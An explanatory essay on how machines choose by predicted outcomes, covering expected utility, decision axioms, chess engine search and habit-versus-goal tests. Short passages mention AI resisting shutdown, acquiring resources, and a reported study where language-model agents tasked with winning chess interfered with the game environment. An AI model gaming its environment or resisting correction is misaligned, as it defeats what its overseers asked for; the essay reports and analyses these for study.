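# Preferences over world states in machines: choosing by outcomes without general intelligence or self-awareness

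## What does it mean for a machine to prefer one world state to another?

A machine acts on preferences over world states when it chooses actions because of the world states it predicts they will produce. A route planner that compares arrival times and selects the quickest route does this in a small way, and so does a chess program that searches ahead for winning positions. Economists and philosophers developed most of the theory in the twentieth century to describe human choice, and computer scientists later applied it to programs. The theory is now important in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Many of the dangers alignment researchers worry about, such as a system that resists shutdown or finds a harmful shortcut to its goal, arise when a machine predicts which actions lead to which results.

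In everyday speech, only something with a mind prefers anything. The technical sense of the word asks for much less.

### The vocabulary

A *world state* is a description of how things stand at one time, in as much detail as the model in use allows. For a robot that carries coffee from a kitchen to an office, it might consist of where the robot is, whether the cup is full and whether the person at the desk has the coffee, but not the colour of the walls. An *action* is anything the robot can do, such as turning left or pressing the button on the coffee machine. An *outcome* is whatever the preferences rank. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, defines it this broadly in the section *Preferences and Utility*. The outcome is usually the world state that follows a course of action, here the scene at the desk once the trip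 is over. The *history*, or trajectory, is every state and action of the trip, in order.

(Some decision theorists use "state" differently. For Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the best known in economics, states are the things an agent cannot control and is unsure about, such as whether it will rain, while outcomes are what the agent cares about. Here a state can be a result.)

A *policy* is a rule that says which action a system takes in each situation. Even tiny problems allow a great many policies. Poole and Mackworth count about 10^60 for a robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves. A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts which states its actions will lead to, and it can be wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) imagines a pizza drone that has the right goal but sets the pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a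 highway as the delivery address.

### Forecast, ranking and selection

In this model, the system forecasts the outcome of each available action, ranks those outcomes, and selects the action whose forecast outcome ranks highest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, calls this *consequentialist cognition*. His entry of that name in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, describes a reasoner that "does action X because X is forecasted to lead to preferred outcome Y".

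Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only preference is for more paperclips. Someone who predicts that this AI would make itself smarter if it could is assuming that it can forecast the results of improving itself and of not doing so, and that it expects more paperclips if it does. The prediction also assumes that the AI ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them and outputs whichever action it expects to yield more. If any of these assumptions is false, the prediction fails. For example, the AI has no reason to improve itself if it prefers more paperclips but can't tell what self-improvement would do. The same is true if it forecasts perfectly but doesn't rank outcomes, because then it only makes predictions, as a weather model does.

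The definition does not specify how the system finds its action. One method is backward chaining, in which the system starts from the desired outcome, works out what would bring it about, and repeats this step until it reaches something it can do now. For example, coffee on the desk requires a robot at the desk with a full cup, which requires a full cup in the kitchen, which requires pressing the button.

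Poole and Mackworth's textbook definition is looser. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, they write that purposive agents "prefer some states of the world to other states" and act to try to achieve the states they prefer most. They call everything else "nature". They treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the task. A drug-sniffing dog is worth modelling as purposive, but a dog that is just part of the scenery may not be. An agent also doesn't have to know its own preferences. A thermostat has a preference for a pleasant temperature embedded in it, although it arguably does not know this.

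A thermostat fits the textbook's definition but not Yudkowsky's, because it only compares a reading with a setting and flips a switch, without making a forecast. Levine suggests demonstrating this by wiring the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room further and keeps the thermostat switched on. A system that predicted the effect of its own switch, and kept that prediction up to date, would stop. Yudkowsky's stricter definition is more useful for telling such cases apart, and it leaves room for a separate category, pseudoconsequentialism, for behaviour shaped by past success but not guided by a forecast.

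### The ethical theory with a similar name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes its subject, roughly, as the view that whether an act is morally right depends only on its consequences. Consequentialist cognition is a way of choosing acts and has no moral content. The encyclopedia gives an example of an absurd but genuine consequentialist theory, in which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. A program that chose its actions by forecasting the number of goats in Texas would be a consequentialist in the cognitive sense without holding that theory or any other. People's moral views can also differ from the way they choose actions. A convinced utilitarian gets through much of the day on habit, and someone who believes in strict moral duties still plans a train journey backwards from the arrival time.

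### Why a ranking is not enough

The simplest instruction for the coffee robot is a goal, such as bringing coffee. In the University of Waterloo lecture slides *Decision Theory* (2023), a robot with this goal reports that it has no plan when the coffee maker is broken. A *preference ordering*, a ranking of outcomes from better to worse, fixes the problem. A robot that ranks coffee above tea, tea above water, and water above nothing can bring tea instead. If every action led to one known result, the robot would need only this ranking to choose the action with the best outcome.

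Real actions rarely have one known result. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* considers a robot with only enough charge to visit one place, either the coffee room, which carries a 5% risk of damage, or the orange-juice machine, which carries a 1% risk. The robot prefers coffee to juice and either one to damage, but this ranking doesn't determine where it should go. The choice depends on how much better coffee is than juice compared with how bad the damage is, and a ranking doesn't include those amounts.

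If the numbers assigned to outcomes record only their order, averaging them is not a sound way to choose between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. One gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers show only positions in a ranking, the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10 as 5. The second gamble's average would then be 5, making it look better even though the ranking has not changed.

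What the robot needs is a *utility function*, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents preferences, including preferences between gambles. It can then score each action by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s|a) U(s)

P(s|a) is the world model's forecast, the probability that state s follows if the robot takes action a. U(s) is the utility of that state, a number that ranks it against other states and measures how much better or worse it is. The sum runs over all the states that might follow. The selection rule is to take the action with the highest total.

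Suppose the robot values coffee delivered at 1, no coffee at 0 and a spill at −2. Route A goes through a crowded hall, where the robot delivers with probability 0.9 and spills with probability 0.1. Route B goes through a door that is sometimes locked, so the robot delivers with probability 0.75 and otherwise brings nothing.

EU(A) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7

EU(B) = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

The robot takes route B, although it delivers coffee less often that way. Someone who judged it only by cups delivered would think it had made a mistake.

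The robot's choice depends on both its utilities and its forecast. If a spill counted as −1, route A would score 0.8 and win, even though the ranking of the three outcomes would be the same (the tipping point is −1.5). If instead the utilities keep their original values but the hall empties, route A delivers with probability 0.95 and spills with probability 0.05. Its score rises to 0.85, and the robot switches to A because its forecast has changed, though its preferences are the same.

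Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring an agent's utilities by finding gambles that the agent would swap evenly for a certain outcome. On the numbers above, the robot is indifferent between bringing no coffee and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of delivery and a one-third chance of a spill, because 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0. The −2 for a spill represents only that indifference. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so it makes no sense to ask whether this robot dislikes spills more than another robot does.

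### The axioms behind the formula

All this assumes that averaging is the right way to combine utilities and probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern defended the assumption in 1944 with a theorem that starts from preferences alone. They considered an agent that compares lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and imposed four conditions on its preferences:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
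- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity.* If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so terrible that the agent refuses even the tiniest chance of it.
- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

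An agent's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

Poole and Mackworth prove a version of the theorem from slightly different axioms. In their proof, an outcome's utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Every lottery is then equivalent to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the agent prefers the lottery whose equivalent gamble gives the best outcome a higher chance. For the coffee robot, a spill has utility 0, no coffee 2/3 and delivery 1. Route A now scores 0.9 and route B about 0.917, so the robot still prefers B.

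The axioms are open to dispute. Transitivity is the easiest to defend, because an agent whose preferences run in a circle will pay a little for each trade and end up where it began, but poorer. Completeness is harder to defend, and whether it holds depends on what a preference is. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, any machine that always outputs something satisfies completeness automatically. But if a preference is a judgement that one thing is better than another, an agent may have no view about which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether an agent should have to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

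People regularly violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. In one version of his example, which uses a hundred tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. If both options lose the $2,400 on those 66 tickets, the choice is between 34 tickets that pay $2,400 and 33 that pay $2,500, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. Independence rules out the switch because both options lost the same thing. No utility function fits both choices, even though these people are plainly choosing by outcomes.

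So a system can fit the three-part model without maximising expected utility. Bloom and Dixon-Luinenburg note in *Consequentialism*, an entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, that one can evaluate actions by their consequences without obeying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For example, a robot that follows the maximin rule compares actions only by their worst possible outcomes. It forecasts, ranks and selects, but it would refuse route A even if the chance of a spill were one in a billion, which violates the continuity axiom. Yudkowsky's claim that a *coherent* agent needs a utility function once its forecasts are uncertain therefore depends heavily on what "coherent" requires. Designers mostly do give their programs utilities. Poole and Mackworth grant that other theories predict human decisions better, but reply that this does not make those theories the best for an artificial agent.

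The theorem also doesn't specify how an agent makes its choices. It shows that an agent with orderly preferences behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility, but the agent need not store utilities or calculate with them.

### Choices that unfold over time

The coffee robot makes one decision, but most machines make many in a row, and each changes what is possible next. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, which Poole and Mackworth credit to Richard Bellman in 1957. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. In Poole and Mackworth's example, Sam chooses each weekend between partying and relaxing. Partying always brings the higher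 immediate reward (10 against 7 when healthy, 2 against 0 when sick), but a sick Sam has a 50% chance of recovering if he relaxes and only 10% if he parties. If each weekend's reward counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick. A sick Sam gives up the higher immediate reward for a better chance of recovering, and relaxing has a long-run value of 23.81 against 22.0 for partying. Rewards in this model can depend on the action as well as on the states before and after it, so they need not represent a preference over states alone.

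### Preferences, general intelligence and self-awareness

Levine observes that agency comes in degrees, with a thermostat at one end, a chess engine further along, and at the far end a human who chooses goals, revises them and pursues them for decades. Levine asks what increases along this range. Several things do, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

A machine needs very little to have preferences over outcomes. The coffee robot has them, with two routes and three numbers. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), call a chess-playing AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They add that a goal-directed system needs some persistent state to keep track of what it values. Three numbers in memory would be enough. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that scores a system's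 purpose and foresight on separate scales, so a system could score high on one and low on the other. The purpose scale starts at purely reactive behaviour, and the foresight scale rises from trivial predictions to first-order results and then to delayed ones.

General intelligence concerns how much of the world a system's forecasts cover, and how readily it can learn to cover more. Yudkowsky illustrates human breadth with a chain of events: a chess move wins a game, the game wins a tournament, and the prize money rents a car to drive to the supermarket for milk. A chess program forecasts only what happens on the board, but there it chooses by consequences as thoroughly as any system does. A language model trained only to model human text is trained on nearly every subject people write about. If Bengio and colleagues are right that such a model is not goal-directed until further training makes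 it so, then breadth can also come without preferences.

Self-awareness here means representing oneself as oneself and using that representation. It differs from consciousness, which is having experiences. The expected-utility formula doesn't require self-awareness. P relates actions to states and U assigns a number to each state, and neither has to contain an entry for the machine making the choice. The coffee robot does need to track its own position, but it can store that as one more coordinate, alongside the position of the cup, without connecting it to the machine that runs the calculation or to the numbers that define its preferences.

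## How does a chess program choose moves by their outcomes?

A chess program searches ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best one. Shannon (1950) set out this method in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, using an approximate formula to score positions. Engines are far stronger now but still work this way in outline.

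### Moves, replies and minimax

The program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's legal replies to each, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. These moves form a tree with the current position at its root. The rules of chess determine exactly how each move changes the board, so the program can predict the position after any sequence of moves without error.

In tic-tac-toe a computer can follow every branch to the end of the game, because there are only 5,478 legal positions. Chess has about 10^47, according to Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs. A chess program therefore has to stop at some depth and estimate how good each position is from there. It does this with an *evaluation function*, which in traditional programs is a weighted sum:

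h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

Each f measures one feature of position s, such as the balance of pieces, the safety of the king or control of the centre, and each weight c sets how much that feature counts. A positive total favours the program and a negative one favours the opponent.

The program then passes the scores back up the tree, using a procedure called *minimax*. When it is the program's turn, a position gets the score of the best available move. When it is the opponent's turn, the position gets the lowest score among the available moves, because the opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

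Suppose the program has two moves. Move A allows replies worth +3 and −5, and move B allows replies worth +1 and 0.

value of A = min(+3, −5) = −5

value of B = min(+1, 0) = 0

The program plays B. It gives up the chance of +3 because it expects the opponent to answer A with the other reply.

Minimax resembles the coffee robot's maximin rule, but it predicts what the opponent will do, whereas the robot's rule ignores how likely a spill is. Plaat points out that a minimax program in effect plays against itself, since it assumes that the opponent uses the same algorithm. In terms of expected utility, the program assigns probability 1 to the opponent's strongest reply. With a different forecast, the same preferences can produce a different move. If this opponent overlooked the −5 reply nine times in ten and played the +3 reply instead, A would be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × (−5) = 2.2, more than B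 can yield after any reply.

The depth limit also causes errors. *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) describes a depth-limited program as behaving as if the game stopped at the search horizon. If the last move in a line is a queen taking a defended pawn, the evaluation counts the extra pawn but not the recapture of the queen on the next move. Engines reduce this problem by continuing to search captures and checks until the position is quiet.

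### Alpha-beta pruning

A program can often find the minimax value without searching the whole tree. In the example, suppose it searches B first and finds that B is worth 0. It then turns to A and looks at the −5 reply first. A can now be worth at most −5, because the opponent would choose another reply only if it were even worse for the program. B guarantees 0, so the program can reject A without examining the +3 reply, which couldn't raise A's value above −5 even if it were worth +100.

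The method is called *alpha-beta pruning*, after the two bounds that the program updates as it searches. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee for itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold the program to. When alpha is at least as high as beta, the program abandons that part of the tree. Here B sets alpha to 0, and the −5 reply lowers beta to −5.

The saving depends on the order of search. If the program looks at A's +3 reply first, it has to look at the −5 reply as well, and if it searches A before B, it has to examine all four replies. In a tree with w moves at every position and a depth of d, plain minimax evaluates w^d final positions. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta evaluates only

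w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For ten moves and a depth of six, that is 1,999 positions instead of a million. In the best case, then, a program can look about twice as far ahead in the same time. To get close to this, programs search to a shallow depth, use the results to order the moves for a slightly deeper search, and repeat. They also store positions they have already searched, since the same position can arise from different move orders. Plaat reports that in strong programs the first move tried turns out to be the best at more than 90% of positions.

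Pruning doesn't change the value that minimax finds. A system can therefore choose by outcomes without forecasting every outcome, as long as it can show that the ones it skips could not affect the choice.

### The preference and the estimate

In chess, a win is better than a draw, and a draw is better than a loss. Programs usually represent this preference by giving the results the values +1, 0 and −1. The evaluation function forecasts the result. *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (Hsu, 2025) describes a perfect evaluation function, which would give 1 for every won position, 0 for every drawn one and −1 for every lost one. A program with this function would need to look only one move ahead. Real evaluation functions count pieces because having more pieces usually helps a player win.

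The difference shows up when a program can win by giving up pieces. Suppose it can force checkmate in three moves by sacrificing its queen. The evaluation function gives the position just after the sacrifice a very low score. If the search reaches the checkmate, the program counts it as a win under the rules and gives up the queen. If the checkmate lies beyond the search limit, the program keeps the queen. Its preference is the same in both cases, but its forecast is worse in the second.

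A chess program is better described as preferring to win than as preferring pieces, because it drops its estimate of a position whenever it can get the actual result. One could object that a program whose search never reaches the end of a game really prefers pieces, since piece counts are most of what it ranks. If we consider such a program alone and in the middle of a game, the two descriptions fit about equally well.

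AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, represents its preference over outcomes separately from its prediction of them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained it by having it play against itself, with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. The rules determine each game's result, z, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. A neural network takes a position and outputs v, an estimate of the expected value of z, and training reduces the squared error (z − v)². The preference is set by z, so an error in v is a wrong prediction and doesn't change which results count as good.

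Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, estimated only the probability of winning, which is enough for Go when every game ends in a win or a loss. Chess also has draws, so the program needs a value for a draw, just as the coffee robot needed a value for a spill.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds the tree one line at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network then outputs a value for that position and a probability for each legal move that reflects how promising the move looks before any search. The program uses the position's value to update the average value of each move along the line.

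At each position on the way down, the search picks the move with the highest total of two terms. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the formula:

a = argmax_a [Q(s,a) + U(s,a)]

U(s,a) = C(s) × P(s,a) × √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a from position s. P(s,a) is the network's initial probability for the move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has visited the move, and the sum under the root is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. U is large for moves with a high initial probability and few visits, and it shrinks as a move's visits accumulate. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes the formula as a balance between exploiting actions with high estimated value and exploring actions with a high initial probability but few visits.

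C(s) sets how much weight exploration gets, and it grows slowly with the number of visits N(s) to the position:

C(s) = log((1 + N(s) + c_base) / c_base) + c_init

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's design. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists default values of 1.75 for c_init and 38,739 for c_base, so C stays close to 1.75 until a position has had thousands of visits.

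Suppose the search has tried one move 80 times, with an average value of 0.10 and an initial probability of 0.6. It has tried the only other move 20 times, with an average of 0.05 and a probability of 0.4. With C at 1.75, the totals are:

first move: 0.10 + 1.75 × 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.23

second move: 0.05 + 1.75 × 0.4 × 10/21 ≈ 0.38

The next simulation goes to the second move, even though the first has done better so far. If the second move's average stays at 0.05, the search returns to the first after about twenty more visits. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a move with few visits may have a high average by luck.

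The formula guides the search and does not represent what the program prefers. U only directs the next simulation to a position where the forecast may still improve, and it is not part of any position's value.

AlphaZero averages values where minimax takes the best or worst. In the earlier example, a plain average of the replies would give A a value of −1 and B a value of 0.5. But the search favors replies that are good for the opponent, so most visits to A would soon go to the −5 reply. If nine visits in ten went there, A's average would be −4.2, close to its minimax value. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because errors in its evaluations tend to cancel out, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root.

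AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for the version of Stockfish it played. It could afford this because its network directed the search to fewer and better lines. (Whether a trained network can also look ahead internally, with no tree at all, is a separate question.)

### Stockfish today

Stockfish, the strongest engine in current championships, combines alpha-beta search with a neural network that evaluates positions. For most of its history, programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, and Plaat's textbook still describes it that way. Stockfish 12 introduced a small network that runs efficiently on an ordinary processor, and Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation.

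The latest version, Stockfish 19, has a single network. Its developers trained it on hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had rescored, so Stockfish, an alpha-beta engine, now learns to evaluate positions partly from an engine of AlphaZero's type. Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. These changes replaced most of how the program forecasts outcomes, but it still ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss.

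### Changing the ranking but not the model

Some engines let the user change the value of a draw. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Contempt Factor* describes the traditional version, in which a program scores a draw as slightly bad against an opponent presumed to be weaker, and so avoids early draws.

A single score can hide how likely a draw is. Lc0's network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) compares two drawn games from the same championship final. In one, Stockfish showed an even score from move 22 on, while Lc0 gave both sides solid winning chances and put the chance of a draw below half until move 50. The other was a dead draw from early on. If a draw counts as exactly halfway between a win and a loss, a program is indifferent between an evenly balanced position where both sides have solid winning chances and one that is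 almost certain to be drawn.

Lc0 normally scores a draw as 0. Setting that score to −1 makes a draw as bad as a loss for White, as in "Armageddon" games, which White must win. In the table below, the chances for the sharp move come from a sample of Lc0's output, and those for the quiet move are invented.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is 0 | Value if a draw is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
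| Sharp | 0.395 | 0.324 | 0.281 | 0.114 | −0.210 |
| Quiet | 0.250 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.200 | −0.500 |

White plays the quiet move with normal scoring and the sharp one when a draw counts as −1. The choice switches at a draw score of about −0.23. The network predicts the same chances throughout, so only the preference has changed. In a deeper search, the opponent's expected replies also change, because the program assumes that a draw is now as good for the opponent as it is bad for White.

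The setting had less effect than the developers hoped and did little to change which openings the engine chose (Lc0, 2023). Version 0.30 added another way to avoid draws. The user enters the difference in playing strength between the two sides, and the engine adjusts its predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to match. The developers call this "contempt" too, but it changes the forecast without changing the value of a draw. Someone who saw only the engine's moves might not be able to tell which setting the user had changed.

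The adjustment also doesn't change the network's initial move probabilities, so the engine's first suggestions don't reflect the new setting. The developers therefore advise letting the search run for at least 10,000 positions.

A ranking of results can also omit differences that matter to a player, such as how quickly a win comes. Checkmate in three moves and checkmate in thirty both score +1, so a program with only that ranking does not favor the faster one. Lc0 has a separate setting that gives shorter wins a small bonus, but only when the engine is already well ahead.

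### The board as the whole world

For a chess program, a world state is a chess position. AlphaZero's network receives a position as 119 grids, each 8×8. Most of them record where each side's pieces are now and where they were over the previous seven steps. The rest record which side is to move, the castling rights, the move count, and the number of moves without progress. AlphaZero represents its possible actions as 4,672 ways of moving a piece and sets the probability of any illegal move to zero.

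The state has to include slightly more than where the pieces stand. Hsu gives an arrangement of pieces in which Black can gain a great advantage if it still has the right to castle, but will soon be checkmated if it doesn't. The state also has to include how often positions have occurred, because a position that occurs three times is a draw.

The state contains nothing else. It includes the opponent's pieces but not whether the opponent is tired or careless. The software around the search handles other information. Lc0, for example, has settings for the clock, the memory it may use and the opponent's name, but no move in the search tree changes them. The search has no branch in which the computer gets a faster processor or someone bribes the opponent to resign.

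### Narrow and cross-domain consequentialism

Yudkowsky counts a program that searches far ahead in the game tree as a consequentialist within a narrow domain. A tournament player can plan past checkmate to winning money, renting a car and buying milk, but the engine's tree ends at checkmate. To plan further, the engine would need states that include money, and actions such as renting a car. A deeper search or a more accurate evaluation would not add these. An AI that could learn many domains and reason across them would, in Arbital's words, "start to be a consequentialist about the real world".

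Alignment researchers have disagreed over whether a chess program is fully goal-directed. Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing AI as an example to argue that AI systems with goals would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. One critic of such arguments replied that chess and Go programs seem fully goal-directed and have become superhuman, but have never tried to shut down other programs on the same computer to free up processing power. The critic said that a theory that can't explain this is not very useful. Another researcher concluded that a chess program must either not be fully goal-directed or have a fundamentally limited understanding of the world.

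A chess program's limited world model explains why it doesn't take over another program's memory better than a lack of goal-directedness does. The program picks the option it expects to lead to the best result, but only from the options it can represent, and taking over memory isn't one of them. Calling it "not fully goal-directed" for that reason confuses the way it chooses with the range of options it has.

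A program can affect things that its model leaves out. One participant in the same debate imagined a variant of AlphaZero whose network controls how the search tree grows. A very wide search might use up the computer's memory, and the operating system might then close other programs to make room. If the extra memory led to better play, training could reinforce searching that way, though the network would have no representation of the other programs. This behaviour would be pseudoconsequentialist because training would select it for its past results, even though the program chooses its chess moves by forecast. The thought experiment depends on details of memory management.

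Systems with broader models and more kinds of action can behave differently. In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, some language-model agents given the task of winning at chess interfered with the game's environment.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argues that a program can plan without pursuing a goal in the world, and gives Google Maps as an example. It finds a plan that leads to an outcome its user wants, but a human carries out the plan. Shah sees no reason to expect that every planning program will seek resources or resist interference. A critic replied that Google Maps works only within the map it was given, whereas a generally intelligent planner would build its own model of the world. The critic added that who carries out a plan matters little if the person following it doesn't understand it.

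The second reply has merit, because a chess engine that prints a move for someone else to play chooses that move in the same way as one that controls a robot arm. It matters more which outcomes the program ranks. A route planner compares routes by travel time, assuming that someone drives them. It doesn't compare a world where the driver follows its advice with one where the driver ignores it, so it has no basis for preferring either.

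## Does a learned habit count as a preference over outcomes?

Many animals and machines act effectively without searching ahead, because practice has reinforced whatever worked before. Such a habit is not a preference over outcomes by Yudkowsky's definition, because the animal or machine doesn't choose the action by forecasting its results. Habit and forecasting can produce identical behaviour while conditions stay the same, but the behaviour differs when an action stops leading to its usual result or when that result loses its value.

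### Behaviour selected by its past results

Pseudoconsequentialism, or behaviour shaped by past success without a forecast, includes more than habits. Arbital's first example is natural selection. Spiders whose webs caught food left more descendants, so the genes for weaving spread. It is therefore roughly right that spiders weave webs because webs catch prey, although natural selection did not predict that they would.

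A rat that has learned a maze may run a series of turns that ended at food pellets last time. A program that has learned Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may repeat moves that used to win. In both cases we can fairly say that the behaviour happens because of the outcome, as long as the maze and the game stay roughly as they were.

Human genes spread in an environment where sex usually led to children. Contraception broke that link, and natural selection did not immediately adjust. People who use contraception do forecast, because they expect it to prevent pregnancy. Natural selection therefore produced creatures that make forecasts without making any itself, and the process that trains a neural network could do the same.

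A system that forecasts can also fail after a change, as Levine's pizza drone did when it had the right goal but a wrong map. It is more useful to look at what a system does once it has learned about the change. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed takes another road on the next trip, whereas someone driving out of habit may turn towards the bridge several more times.

### Spoiling the reward

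Animal psychologists turned this idea into an experiment called *outcome devaluation*. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then used lithium chloride injections to make some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but no food came out.

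If pressing had produced the food that made the rats ill, they could have learned from that to stop pressing. Because the food was withheld, a rat could respond to the change only by combining two things it had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now bad. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference.

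In 1985 Dickinson reported that rats with limited training pressed a lever less when the food lost its value, while rats with extended training kept pressing. He argued that the habit came not from the amount of practice itself but from the steady rate at which a well-practised rat presses, which means it no longer experiences a connection between pressing more and getting more food. Brief training that kept this connection weak also tended to produce habits. The same lever press can therefore be a goal-directed action in one rat and a habit in another.

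In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) explain that the test works because a goal, unlike a habit, can combine with new knowledge about the world to produce new behaviour. They describe a version in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If a rat stops going to the old location after very little training, researchers take this as evidence that the rat represents a goal.

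### The same test in a small maze

The test is easy to run on a machine. Suppose that going left from the entrance of a maze leads to a west room, and going right leads to an east room. Each room has a door with food behind it, worth 10 in the west room and 6 in the east room.

One common way to learn the maze is to store a value for each action in each place and correct it after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

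Q(s,a) is the stored value of taking action a in place s. The reward is r, the next place is s′, and the maximum is the highest stored value among the actions available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the stored value. After enough trips, going left from the entrance has a value of 10 and going right has a value of 6. The table doesn't record where either action leads.

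The experimenter now replaces the west food with something worthless, then places the system directly in the west room until the stored value of the door there falls to 0. The system learns this without revisiting the entrance. The value of going left from the entrance is still 10, because the formula updates it only when the system takes that step, so the system goes left when it is returned to the entrance. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such trip lowers the value, to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.90, and the system turns right only after the fifth trip.

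A planner instead stores where each action leads and how much each food is worth. At the entrance, it traces the left path to food now worth 0 and the right path to food worth 6, so it turns right on its first try.

Some systems fall in between, storing where each action usually leads and, separately, how much each end point is worth. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a *successor representation*. When the west food loses its value, the system looks up "left leads to the west food", finds that this food is worth 0, and turns right. Suppose instead that the food stays good but the experimenter bolts the west door, again letting the system discover this only from inside the room. The system goes left, because its stored prediction is still that left leads to good food.

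| What the system stores | First choice after the west food loses its value | First choice after the west door is bolted |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each action | Left | Left |
| Usual end points and their worth | Right | Left |
| Where each step leads, and the worth of each food | Right | Right |

The system in the middle row acts on a preference over outcomes, because it predicts outcomes and ranks them. But its predictions can be out of date even when it has learned the facts needed to correct them. Changing the route to the reward would therefore distinguish the system from a planner, while changing the reward's value would not.

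A system that stores action values can pass both tests if it also remembers individual steps and replays them between trips. Replaying the memory "left led to the west room" would lower the value of going left to 0 before the system returned to the entrance. The remembered steps then serve as a simple world model that the system uses before it has to choose.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

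In the maze, the designer knows what each system stores. Trial-and-error training might teach a neural network to predict internally, even if the network looks like a store of habits. Since 2024, researchers have examined the insides of several game-playing networks to check for this.

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero suggests moves for the engine's search to explore. It is trained to give each move a probability close to that move's share of the visits in a search, so in principle it could learn which moves a search tends to select without looking ahead itself. Even with no search tree, the network is strong, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

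*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) presents the first evidence that the neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4, the square the rook will move to next.

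The network has a separate internal representation for each square of the board. The researchers ran it on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the representation of one square from the altered run into the original run. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, doing this to the square of White's next move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For the most influential other square, the average reduction was only 0.55. This comparison excludes the squares of the first move and the alteration, which also matter for simpler reasons.

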